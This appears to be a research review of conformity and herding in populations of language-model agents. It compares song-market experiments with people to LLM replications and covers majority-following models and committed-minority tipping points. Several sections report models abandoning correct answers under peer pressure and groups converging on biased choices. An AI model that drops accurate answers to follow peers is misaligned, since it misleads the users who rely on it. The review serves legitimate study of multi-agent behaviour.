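In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 website visitors, who could listen to, rate and download them. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and zero downloads, so comparing them showed how much the outcome could vary from the same starting point.

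When visitors could see the counts, popular songs became more popular, and it became harder to predict which songs would succeed. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of placing them at random in a grid. The best songs, judged by the choices of visitors who saw no counts, never did very badly, and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

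The winners were less arbitrary than this might suggest. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) reanalyzes the data and notes that the same song was the most popular in every world of the second experiment but one, where it lost to a song that did not do particularly well elsewhere.

### Replacing the visitors with language models

Hashemi and colleagues used 48 newly generated songs, which could not have been in the models' training data. Each agent received a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It read the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and stated whether it would recommend each song to others. The program then updated the counts before the next agent took its turn.

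For each of 13 models, the researchers ran one independent world of 1,440 agents, which saw no recommendation counts, and 16 worlds of 720 agents each, which saw the counts beside the song titles. Eight of these 16 worlds had weak influence, with titles in random order, and eight had strong influence, with the most recommended titles first. The experiment used 168,480 agents in total. A song's share of the recommendations in the independent world measures its intrinsic appeal to that model.

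Two numbers summarise what the counts did. Divergence measures how far a world ended up from the independent one:

D = Σ p(i) ln(p(i)/q(i))

Here p(i) is song i's share of the recommendations in the world, q(i) is its share in the independent world, and the sum runs over all songs. D is zero if the shares match. (The researchers add half a recommendation to every song's count first, because a song with no independent recommendations could otherwise make D infinite.)

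Unpredictability, U, measures how far the worlds differ from each other. It is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds, taken over all songs and all pairs of worlds:

U = average of |pⱼ(i) − pₖ(i)|

Suppose there are only two songs and two worlds with visible counts.

| | Song X | Song Y | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent world | 60% | 40% | |
| World 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23 |
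| World 2 | 30% | 70% | 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) = 0.18 |

The mean divergence is about 0.2. Each song's share differs by 60 percentage points between the worlds, so U is 0.6. If both worlds had ended at 90% and 10%, the mean divergence would have been about the same, but U would have been zero because the counts would have exaggerated an existing preference in the same way in both worlds. A high U means the result depends on what happened in each world.

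### How strongly the models herded

All 13 models diverged from their independent choices under both weak and strong influence. Their mean divergence was about nine times that of humans under weak influence and four times under strong influence.

The gap narrows because ranking the songs affected people much more than it affected the models. Strong influence increased the models' divergence by about 65%, which implies that it increased the human figure nearly fourfold. Part of the human increase was probably due to the songs' positions rather than their popularity. People choosing from a long list favour the top even when the order is random, whereas most of the models chose about equally from all 48 positions. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) cites a successor to Music Lab in which a song or story's position mattered twice as much as social influence.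 The weak-influence comparison avoids this problem because popular songs had no better positions than others.

Unpredictability (U) can be expressed as the share of one world's recommendations that would have to move to other songs to match another world's, which is 24 times U when there are 48 songs. For two random halves of the independent population, this share is about 7%. Under strong influence, it averages about 70% for models that answer directly and 37% for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Three of the five reasoning models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were slightly less unpredictable than people under strong influence. All 13 models were more unpredictable than people under weak influence.

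Reasoning models also diverged less, but it isn't clear that reasoning was the cause. Models with higher scores on a general capability index herded less, and reasoning models scored much higher on average. Two low-scoring reasoning models gave conflicting evidence about which factor mattered. DeepSeek-R1 diverged less under strong influence than every model that answers directly, but GPT-5 nano, which has the same capability score, did not.

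### The influence of the first 30 agents

Hashemi and colleagues also tested how well the recommendations of the first 30 agents in each world, about 4% of the total, predicted those of the rest. They compared this with how well a song's intrinsic appeal predicted its final popularity. The table shows both as correlations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| | Intrinsic appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Intrinsic appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
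|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.998 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models, average | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

The first 30 agents were the better predictor in 12 of 13 models under weak influence (all but GPT-5) and in all 13 under strong influence. Among people, the first 30 were the better predictor only under strong influence.

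The early recommendations must have influenced the later ones, because the first 30 agents usually predicted later choices better than the 1,440 agents in the independent world did, and identical starting conditions led to different outcomes. If early and late agents agreed only because they shared the same taste, the 1,440 agents should have predicted better, since there are more of them.

The researchers chose the figure of 30, however, and it doesn't mark the point at which a world's outcome was decided. The second agent already saw the first one's recommendations, and the thirtieth saw those of 29 agents. If most of the first 30 were following the first five, a much smaller group set the result. These correlations can't show how many agents were in that group.

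### Whether a group recovers

According to Van de Rijt, an inferior option keeps an early lead only if the next person chooses it with a probability at least as high as its share of past choices. Suppose that only 15% of people would choose A over B on their own, but 95% of the first choosers happened to pick A. If later people give equal weight to their own preference and to the crowd, 55% of them choose A. That is still a majority, but it is less than 95%, so A's share falls. The people after them see a smaller majority for A and choose it less often, until B takes over.

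In the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, participants had to say which of three lines matched another after hearing several actors all give the same wrong answer. They agreed with the actors 37% of the time, but only 9% of the time when one person had already given the right answer. If participants answering in turn replaced the actors, the wrong answer would therefore soon die out.

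Van de Rijt checked for the same process in Music Lab by splitting each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and correlating the song ranking in each half with the ranking in the independent world. The correlation was higher in the later half in 15 of 16 worlds. In the experiment with a random grid, it rose on average from 0.63 to 0.78, close to the 0.79 expected if visitors had ignored the counts. The recovery was less complete in the experiment with a ranked list, where the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with the 0.75 expected if visitors had ignored the counts.

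Following others may even have helped listeners find good songs. Van de Rijt suggests that the earliest visitors, who had 48 unknown songs and no popularity counts to guide them, sampled a few and often missed the best ones. Later visitors tended to start with popular songs, which were usually good.

In a harsher test, Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, reversed the download counts partway through, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular and so on. They found that false popularity became real for most songs. Van de Rijt reads the same data as evidence of recovery, because in all 20 pairs of songs where the reversal favoured the worse song, that song's advantage shrank. By the second half of the downloads after the reversal, the best song was ahead of the worst again in both worlds, by 99 to 58 in one and 75 to 74 in the other. The two readings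 are compatible if a false lead helps a song only temporarily, but the experiment ended too early to confirm this.

When Hashemi and colleagues applied the split-half test to language models, some worlds moved towards intrinsic appeal and others moved away. Under strong influence, the average change was close to zero. This lack of correction matters less for GPT-5, whose worlds stayed close to its independent preferences throughout, than for Gemma 3 4B, whose worlds began almost unrelated to its independent preferences and remained so. Because the worlds ended after 720 agents, the researchers don't rule out a later recovery.

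### How far the comparison with people holds

Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as a rough benchmark, because their agents did a different task from the human participants. The agents read lyrics instead of listening to music, and recommended songs instead of downloading them. Nobody has yet run the agents' version of the task with people. Comparisons between models don't have this problem, since every model had the same songs and instructions.

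The limit of four songs per agent probably affects the results a good deal. People in Music Lab also sampled about four songs on average, but each could choose how many. An agent that must pick exactly four from a list of titles may never read a good song with a low count, and a song that no agent reads can't recover. When agents picked 12 songs instead, mean divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Unpredictability fell much less, from 0.024 to 0.020, so reading more songs kept the worlds closer to the model's own taste without making their winners much easier to predict.

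All the agents in a world were also copies of one model and differed only in their personas. A mix of models might include more agents that resist an early favourite, but it might also include some that follow more readily.

Finally, the agents weren't rewarded for accuracy, and it's debatable whether following the counts was a mistake. The instructions asked whether an agent would recommend a song to others, and a high count is a reasonable sign that others like it. The count is misleading only because many of the agents who raised it were also following it, much as in the rational cascades described earlier.

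### From songs to questions with a right answer

Taste in music might be a special case, because an agent can't check whether a song is good. *Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) compared opinion questions with factual ones. GPT-4o mini answered a multiple-choice question, read one peer's answer and answered again. In the version below, the peer always gave the answer that the model had considered second most likely.

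| Questions | Kind | Model changed its answer |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Factual | 9% |
| Social IQA (everyday social situations) | Opinion | 16% |
| MMLU-Pro | Factual | 51% |
| GPQA Diamond | Factual | 58% |
| OpinionQA (opinion surveys) | Opinion | 61% |
| GlobalOpinionQA (international opinion surveys) | Opinion | 69% |

How often the model conformed depended more on whether it knew the right answer than on whether one existed. Working alone, GPT-4o mini got 93% of the ARC questions right but only 45% of MMLU-Pro and 35% of GPQA Diamond. On the two harder tests, it conformed almost as often as on opinion surveys. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) likewise finds that models conform most when they cannot check an answer independently. The song experiment is therefore probably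 a better guide to hard factual questions than to easy ones.

The number of peers who disagree seems to influence a model less on factual questions than on opinion questions. In another test, Cho and colleagues told the model how many peers agreed and disagreed with it. The larger the majority against it, the more often it changed its answer, but this relationship was about twice as strong for opinion questions (a correlation of 0.47) as for factual ones (0.23). The model also followed its peers more when it read about the disagreeing peers first, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that the last answers in a text had the most influence.

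On MMLU-Pro, the single peer changed half of the model's answers but lowered its accuracy only from 45% to 41%. The drop was small because the peer's answer was sometimes right and many changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

Cho and colleagues found a case where more herding went with higher accuracy. Five copies of GPT-4o mini answered difficult MMLU-Pro questions, read each other's answers and revised once. A group scored a point only if all five ended on the right answer. Groups scored 18% when the researchers presented the answers neutrally and 29% when they presented them as persuasively as possible, with reasons attached, disagreeing peers first and each peer described as having a graduate degree. Agents also changed their answers more often with the persuasive presentation (63% of the time, up from 55%).

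But writing out reasons may have helped more than herding did. Agents that wrote out their reasoning and never saw a peer's answer scored 23%. They agreed unanimously on only 28% of questions, so they were right about four times in five when they agreed. The persuaded groups agreed on 54% of questions and were right on only about half of those.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measured helpful and harmful changes of answer separately. Four small open models answered 2,500 questions, read responses from six scripted peers and answered again. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned a correct answer 62.9% of the time, up from 15.6% in the baseline. When all six were right, the models corrected a wrong answer 51.5% of the time, up from 32.7%.

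Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. But the baseline exaggerates the difference because the right answer already leads by three votes to one. Moving from that lead to six right answers is a smaller change than moving to none. The final rates, 62.9% and 51.5%, are much closer than the increases. The researchers point out that the questions a model first gets wrong are also likely to be harder, and that the peers gave no reasons that might have helped it.

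It is also unclear whether resisting herding would make the reasoning models more accurate. Ideally, a model would resist wrong peers and still listen to right ones. Hashemi and colleagues summarise Hussain and Nielbo's results as showing that reasoning makes models better at both on questions whose answers they can derive. On GPQA and SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, getting better at one still meant getting worse at the other. With songs, no peer is right or wrong, so a model that herds less might be better at judging the evidence or might just pay less attention to others.

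In all three of these studies of factual questions, the peers' answers came from a script or a single round, so no long record could build up as it did with the songs. Van de Rijt's condition suggests roughly what might happen if one did. When six peers gave the same wrong answer, Gemma-2-9B switched from a correct answer only 18% of the time. Most copies of Gemma that would answer correctly on their own would therefore still do so, and their answers would soon shrink a wrong majority. Qwen2.5-7B switched from a correct answer 96% of the time when six peers were wrong, but only 4% of the time in the baseline, where the right answer was ahead. Among copies of Qwen, the outcome would depend heavily on which answer was ahead early on.

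## How strong must conformity be for a small early lead to decide the outcome?

Under van de Rijt's condition, an early lead lasts only if the next agent picks the leading option at least as often as that option's current share. Whether it does depends on how sharply an agent's choice responds to the majority it sees. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) measured this response in ten language models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families.

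Each group started evenly divided between two meaningless options, the letters k and z. At every step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents' current letters, and asked which letter it would support. The agents had no memory and didn't see their own letter. The program repeatedly swapped the two letters at random so that a model's bias toward one of them would cancel out.

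### The majority-following curve

Let m be option A's lead, meaning A's share of the group minus B's. A 70:30 split gives m = 0.4. In every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability that an agent picked A was close to

P(m) = ½(1 + tanh(βm)).

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Equivalently, the log-odds of picking A are 2βm. If β is zero, the agent is equally likely to pick either option.

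In one round, each agent updates once on average, and the lead m changes by about tanh(βm) − m. For a small lead, tanh(βm) is nearly βm, so the change is about (β − 1)m. The lead therefore shrinks if β is below 1 and grows if β is above 1.

| Current share of A | Next agent picks A if β = 0.8 | Next agent picks A if β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 54% | 57% |
| 70% | 65% | 77% |
| 93% | 80% | 93% |
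| 98% | 82% | 95% |

With β = 0.8, the next agent's probability of picking A is always lower than A's current share while A leads, so even a 98% majority shrinks until the group is evenly split. With β = 1.5, a 55% majority grows until m reaches about 0.86, which puts 93% of the group on one side. It stops growing there because an agent facing a unanimous group still dissents about 5% of the time.

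These are averages, and a small group can depart from them. With β = 1.5, the drift and noise formulas in De Marzo and colleagues (2024) imply that a 56:44 lead grows into a lasting majority about 72% of the time in a group of 50 and more than 99% of the time in a group of 1,000.

Full agreement requires a higher β. The chance that an agent dissents from a unanimous group is about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has fewer than one dissenter per round on average only if β is above ½ ln N. This threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. A group with β = 1.5 can therefore settle a majority vote easily but would rarely satisfy a unanimity rule. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku reached it in none.

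More capable models had a higher β in the letter experiment but herded less in the song experiment of Hashemi and colleagues. The tasks may explain the difference, because an agent can form its own view of lyrics but has only the majority to guide its choice between two meaningless letters. The letter experiment also leaves out an agent's attachment to its own earlier answer, which made GPT-4.1 hard to persuade in the moral debates. The measured β is therefore probably too high for agents that answer alone first.

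### How large a lead can overcome a preference

On most questions, a model already leans one way. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added this preference to the curve as a term h:

P(m) = ½(1 + tanh(β(m + h))).

A positive h acts like a permanent head start for A. With β = 1.5 and h = 0.1, an agent facing an evenly divided group picks A 57% of the time. A ends up with the majority unless B starts with more than about 66% of the group, in which case B keeps its lead and settles near 88%, even though every agent leans towards A.

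A strong enough preference for A keeps the group from getting stuck on B. With β = 1.5, B can't last if agents in an evenly divided group would pick A more than about 60% of the time. With β = 3, that threshold rises to 93%. Strongly conforming agents can therefore stay on B even if they would nearly always choose A in an evenly divided group, but only if at least nine-tenths of them start on B.

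In the experiments, some groups kept their starting majority and others returned to the model's usual choice. Groups of 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B chose between classifying people by gender self-identification and by biological sex. From an even split, they always moved towards self-identification. When 70% to 80% of agents started with biological sex, some groups stayed there, and when 90% did, nearly all stayed. When groups of the same model chose between renewable energy and fossil fuels, they always returned to renewables, however few agents started there. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B returned to their usual choice even on the gender question.

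De Marzo and colleagues (2026) then estimated β and h for nine models and about 100 pairs of opinions. The disfavoured option could last in more than 60% of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. They tested the formula on 20 pairs per model by starting groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, and it correctly identified the pairs where groups recovered. They call a group that stays on the disfavoured side "misaligned", but this means only that the group has gone against its usual choice, whether or not that choice is good.

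Knowing the right answer should work like a strong preference. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), when seven peers all gave the same wrong answer, large models went along 7.1% of the time and the smallest models 27.8%. Both rates are far below the majority's share, so a wrong lead would soon shrink. The curve may not fit such questions well, though. It implies that each peer who switches to the right answer lowers the log-odds of conforming by the same amount. But the smallest models' rate fell only to 25.2% when two of the seven peers were right, then to 3.5% when four were. These rates are averages over several models, and averaging can distort the shape of the curve.

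### Noise and the jump to biased consensus

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, breaks β into parts that a developer can partly control:

β = λz/T.

The theory predicts that a group will turn a slight bias into a consensus once the ratio β = λz/T passes about 1. In this ratio, λ is how strongly an agent conforms to each peer, z is the number of peers whose answers it sees, and T is the sampling temperature, where higher values make a model's output more random. If λ is 0.12 and each agent sees ten others, lowering the temperature from 1.5 to 0.8 raises β from 0.8 to 1.5, and a small lead grows instead of fading. In a very large group this change would be sudden, but in groups of the usual size, random variation spreads it over a range of temperatures.

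To test this, Okawa ran simultaneous debates with 11 models on two tasks without right answers. Agents chose between the letters O and I, or decided whether Jane or John should get a given set of duties. Okawa could add a bias of any size by directly raising the probability of one answer. Even a weak bias produced near-unanimous groups at low temperatures, but not at high ones. The change between these outcomes was gradual, as the theory predicts for small groups. Showing each agent fewer of the others' answers also weakened the consensus.

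The same thing happened in more realistic tasks. When GPT-4.1 Nano agents built share portfolios together at a temperature of 0.1, a first-round leaning towards US companies became a consensus within one or two rounds. When GPT-3.5 agents judged which of two answers was better, they converged on favouring answers written by GPT-3.5. The agents also performed worse at low temperatures in both tasks.

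At low temperature, agents that share a slight bias mostly agree even if they ignore each other. In Okawa's model, an agent with no conformity and a slight bias (h = 0.1) picks the favoured answer 55% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.1. Near-unanimity at low temperature is therefore weak evidence of influence by itself. Growth in the bias from round to round is better evidence, and Okawa used these changes to estimate λ for each model. λ was highest for DeepSeek V3 but negative for the GPT models on the Jane and John task, so shared bias may explain the GPT models' agreement better than conformity does.

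Temperature also does not always have the predicted effect. Under Okawa's formula, raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 should cut β to a fifth of its value, but De Marzo and colleagues (2024) tested 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 and saw no substantial change in the curve.

The final lead varied less when groups mixed different models. In groups of three copies of one model (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek V3), it ranged from −0.7 to 0.5, depending on the bias that Okawa added. In mixed groups, it ranged from −0.5 to 0.2. Okawa had predicted the mixed results closely from measurements of the unmixed groups.

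Mixing helps because models with different biases respond most sharply at different points. Suppose every agent has β = 1.5, but half have h = 0.5 and half have h = −0.5. A group of only one kind would end about 99% on its favoured side. In the mixed group, each kind is already so committed to its own side that a small lead moves it little. The average response to a lead has a slope of only 0.9, so the lead dies out. The group ends up split, with 82% of each kind on its own side, so the individual agents are still biased. The benefit disappears if the models share a bias, as they might if they learned from similar data.

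### Why chance matters more in small groups

Accidental early leads are proportionally larger in small groups. If ten agents choose at random, the split is 7:3 or wider about a third of the time, but a split that wide practically never happens with 1,000 agents. A slight preference is therefore more likely to prevail in a large group. Suppose β is 1.5 and agents in an evenly divided group pick A 51.5% of the time. If the group starts evenly split, A wins about 55% of the time with ten agents, 66% with 100 and 91% with 1,000.

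*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a game where agents never see the whole group. Two randomly chosen agents each name one of two words, gaining points if the words match and losing points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters. To simulate large groups with less computation, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to produce each word after every possible history, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities.

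Groups of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and practically all runs with 1,000. The group size at which chance stopped affecting the outcome varied widely. Two Llama 3.1 agents choosing between "short" and "tall" settled on the same word in every run, while chance still affected the outcome in groups of up to about 10,000 Qwen QwQ-32B agents choosing between "Black" and "White".

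A large group doesn't always settle on what its members initially preferred. Flint and colleagues found cases where interaction strengthened a preference, created one among neutral agents, or reversed one. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". This reversal is possible because an agent's first choice doesn't determine how it reacts to later encounters, so it might open with one word but switch readily after hearing the other. Testing single agents before they interact wouldn't show how readily they switch.

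In a small group, the first agent to speak can decide which word wins. In a large group, a few early agents are too small a share to matter much, and the outcome depends mostly on how the models react to each other. A large group can still get stuck on the other word if enough agents start with it, because the mathematics predicts two stable outcomes for many of the word pairs.

### Predicting a cascade from single agents

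If an agent's reactions determine what the group does, thorough measurements of one agent should be enough to predict the outcome. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested this on 1,000 agents in a simulated social network. A few randomly chosen seed agents shared a political post at the start. Every other agent learned how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post and decided whether to share it too. An agent that declined could reconsider when more of those accounts shared the post, but no agent could undo a share.

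The researchers first asked a single agent, running the small model Mistral 7B, whether it would share a post that m of its k contacts had shared. They repeated each question 200 times, for numbers of contacts up to 155. Because agents get several chances, the probability of sharing by the time m contacts have done so is

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)),

where f is the probability of sharing at one exposure. If f is 20% at each of the first three exposures, for example, F is 49%. Baumann and Starnini put these values into an existing theory of how cascades spread through networks.

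The predictions closely matched full simulations with language models, including the percentage of seed agents needed for a post to reach half the network. In random networks where agents had five contacts on average, this percentage ranged from 6% to 21% depending on the post. In networks with a few highly connected hubs, it ranged from 6% to 15%. In sparse networks with two contacts on average, about 2% was enough for the post "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", because an agent with three contacts shared it 82% of the time after one of them had. Agents in the same situation shared the other posts at most 23% of the time.

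Whether an agent shared a post depended on how many contacts it had, as well as the proportion of them that had shared it. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but when 20 of 100 had, it did so 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. When Baumann and Starnini ignored the number of contacts and used an average response, they predicted that posts would take over the hub networks from almost no seed agents.

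The close match results partly from the study's design, as they acknowledge. Their agents saw only the post and the two numbers, so a complete record of responses to those numbers leaves little else to predict. Even this simple case took about two million queries per post, and agents that remember earlier posts or read each other's arguments would require far more measurement. The study also used only one model, one prompt and four posts.

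### Is the critical group size a limit of perception?

For most of the models that De Marzo and colleagues (2024) tested, β fell as the group grew. They define a model's critical group size as the number of agents, N, at which β drops to ½ ln N. In larger groups, full agreement would take impractically long. The critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

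Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, argues that this limit comes from perception, because a model reading a list of 1,000 opinions may not detect that 52% of them are the same. Itkin repeated the experiment with six models, and all of them followed a 75:25 majority at any group size. For GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, weak majorities had less effect in larger groups. When Itkin added the totals for each opinion to the prompt, GPT-4o's β stopped falling as group size increased.

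This is good evidence that the list format causes the decline in GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o can't read the list. When Itkin asked it only which opinion was more common, its answers did not get worse in larger groups. Itkin uses this result to rule out an effect of prompt length, but it also suggests that GPT-4o can find a weak majority when asked to.

De Marzo and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence when they asked models for the most frequent letter in a sequence made up of two different letters, neither accounting for more than 60%. With 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%. But GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to follow the majority even in groups of 20, while GPT-4 Turbo followed it in groups of hundreds. The ability to count evidently doesn't determine which models conform. Perhaps stating the totals works by drawing a model's attention to the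 majority as it decides what to support.

Giving agents a clear count doesn't always remove the effect of group size. Baumann and Starnini gave their agents the exact numbers, but the agents' response to a given proportion still depended on the number of contacts. Their model and task differed from Itkin's, so this result doesn't refute Itkin's explanation for GPT-4o, but it shows that group size can matter for other reasons.

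Itkin also uses a different definition, placing the critical size where β falls to 1. DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9 in groups of all sizes, so it has no critical size by that definition. By the original definition, its critical size is about 45 agents, even with no loss of perception, because larger groups produce more dissenters. The difference in definitions may also be one reason Itkin puts GPT-4o's critical size at about 900 instead of 80.

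For early leads, β = 1 is the more useful limit. At the critical sizes that De Marzo and colleagues reported, β was still about 1.7 for Llama 3 70B and 2.2 for GPT-4o. Groups of that size would rarely become unanimous, but a small early lead could grow until about 96% of the Llama agents, or 99% of the GPT-4o agents, agreed.

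## How few unchanging agents can turn a whole group?

An early lead can fade if the agents behind it change their minds. Committed agents never change theirs, so even a few of them put steady pressure on everyone they meet. Researchers usually study this pressure with the naming game, the word-matching game that Flint and colleagues used in their group-size experiments. Agents gain points only for matching their current partner, not for agreement across the group, but groups still tend to settle on one word because agents learn to say what their recent partners said.

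The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that converts everyone else. To measure it, researchers start with a group that already agrees on one word and add committed agents, which always say a different word.

### The benchmark from people

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) had 194 people play the game online in ten groups of 20 to 30. Partners saw a picture of a face and earned money if they typed the same name for it. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different name.

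In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the members, only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, at least 72% of the other participants were using it. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the tipping point for these groups lay roughly between the two. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the minority that failed.

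A simple calculation shows why the change is so sudden. Suppose each ordinary agent remembers what its last 12 partners said and uses the more common word, choosing at random if there is a tie. If 20% of the group is committed to a new word, only about 1% of ordinary agents will at first hear it often enough to use it. These agents make the new word slightly more common, but it stops spreading before 2% of ordinary agents have switched. If 25% are committed, about 3% of ordinary agents switch at first. That raises the chance of hearing the new word from 25% to 28%, which converts more agents, and the process continues until everyone has switched. The tipping point in this calculation is about 24%, close to the 24.3% that Centola and colleagues found in simulations of large groups.

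They chose a memory of about 12 encounters because it fitted their participants' behaviour, so the close match between model and experiment is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. They also don't expect the 25% threshold to hold everywhere. In their model, a smaller minority can tip a group whose members have shorter memories.

### From 2% to 67% in language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeated the test with four language models choosing between the letters Q and M. Each agent read a record of its last few encounters, including the points it had gained or lost, and picked a letter. When groups of 24 agents started without any history, M won more often than Q with every model.

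| Model | Group size in tests with committed agents | Runs won by M without committed agents (groups of 24) | Committed agents needed to displace M | Committed agents needed to displace Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 40 of 40 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 40 of 40 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 26 of 40 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 36 of 40 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

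Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the weakest preference, and its groups were equally easy to tip in either direction, with a committed share close to that needed in human groups. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started on Q abandoned it without any committed agents.

A preference for one option may not show in an agent's first choice. With no history, Llama 3.1 chose M over Q 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. But it reacted differently to the two letters once it had a history. After one round in which it said M and its partner said Q, and a second in which they said the reverse, it chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped in that history, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

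Small differences of this kind can greatly change the critical mass. Suppose agents remember their last five partners and switch to a new word once a certain number of those partners have said it. The earlier calculation then gives these tipping points for a large group.

| Partners out of five who must say the new word | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any committed agent is enough |
| 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 17% |
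| 4 | 40% |
| 5 | 80% |

Agents without a preference switch at three, which gives a critical mass of 17%. If a preference for the new word makes them switch at two, the critical mass falls to 3%, and if a preference for the old word makes them wait until four, it rises to 40%. Each converted agent helps to convert others, so a slight reluctance weakens every step.

The range of 2% to 67% also reflects differences in how the researchers ran the tests. The 2% is one agent in a group of 48, from an experiment with only three runs, in which agents remembered three encounters instead of five. The 67% comes from Llama 2, the oldest of the models, which did comparatively badly when asked to count the moves in its own history.

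Later work confirms that critical mass depends on the pair of words. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) tested four other models on sets of words such as names of emotions. In groups made up of copies of one DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. Moving the group to a third word first could sometimes make a difficult change easier, though fewer than 10% of the possible indirect routes reduced the total share of committed agents required. A group that resists one alternative may therefore still be vulnerable to another.

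### Well-connected positions

In all of these experiments, every agent could meet every other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed agents on networks where each agent meets only those it is linked to. They reused the word-choice probabilities that Flint and colleagues had recorded for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 instead of querying a language model at every step, which let them run the committed-minority tests with 10,000 agents and 11 pairs of words, such as "short" and "tall". They defined critical mass as the smallest share of committed agents that converted the group in at least half of 200 runs.

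In the most uneven network tested, about half the agents had four or five links and a few had up to 100. The median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they held random ones and 35% when they held the least connected ones.

These figures imply nearly the same number of encounters, although they seem far apart. If each encounter uses a randomly chosen link, as in the main simulations, an agent with 50 links takes part in ten times as many encounters as an agent with five. The table gives the committed agents' share of all places in encounters, calculated from the distribution of links.

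| Position of committed agents | Most uneven network: share of agents | Share of places in encounters | More even network: share of agents | Share of places in encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best connected | 2.6% | 16% | 6.4% | 13% |
| Random | 16.0% | 16% | 12.8% | 13% |
| Least connected | 34.9% | 17% | 15.4% | 13% |

This evidence suggests that well-connected agents have more influence because they interact with others more often, not because they are more persuasive in each interaction. The number of committed agents is therefore a poor measure of their influence when some agents talk to many others and most talk to a few.

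Movement can also lower the share of committed agents needed to turn a group. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated simple agents that adopt the majority view among their neighbours. Committed agents that stayed in place had to make up about 25% of the group, but those that moved even occasionally needed only about a tenth of that share because they met new neighbours.

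Passaro and colleagues' results also vary widely around the medians they report. With Llama, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 could displace the less preferred word in six of nine pairs, and two other conventions collapsed with no committed agents. At the other extreme, in 27 combinations of model, words, network and position, at least 95% of the group had to be committed, so no minority could succeed.

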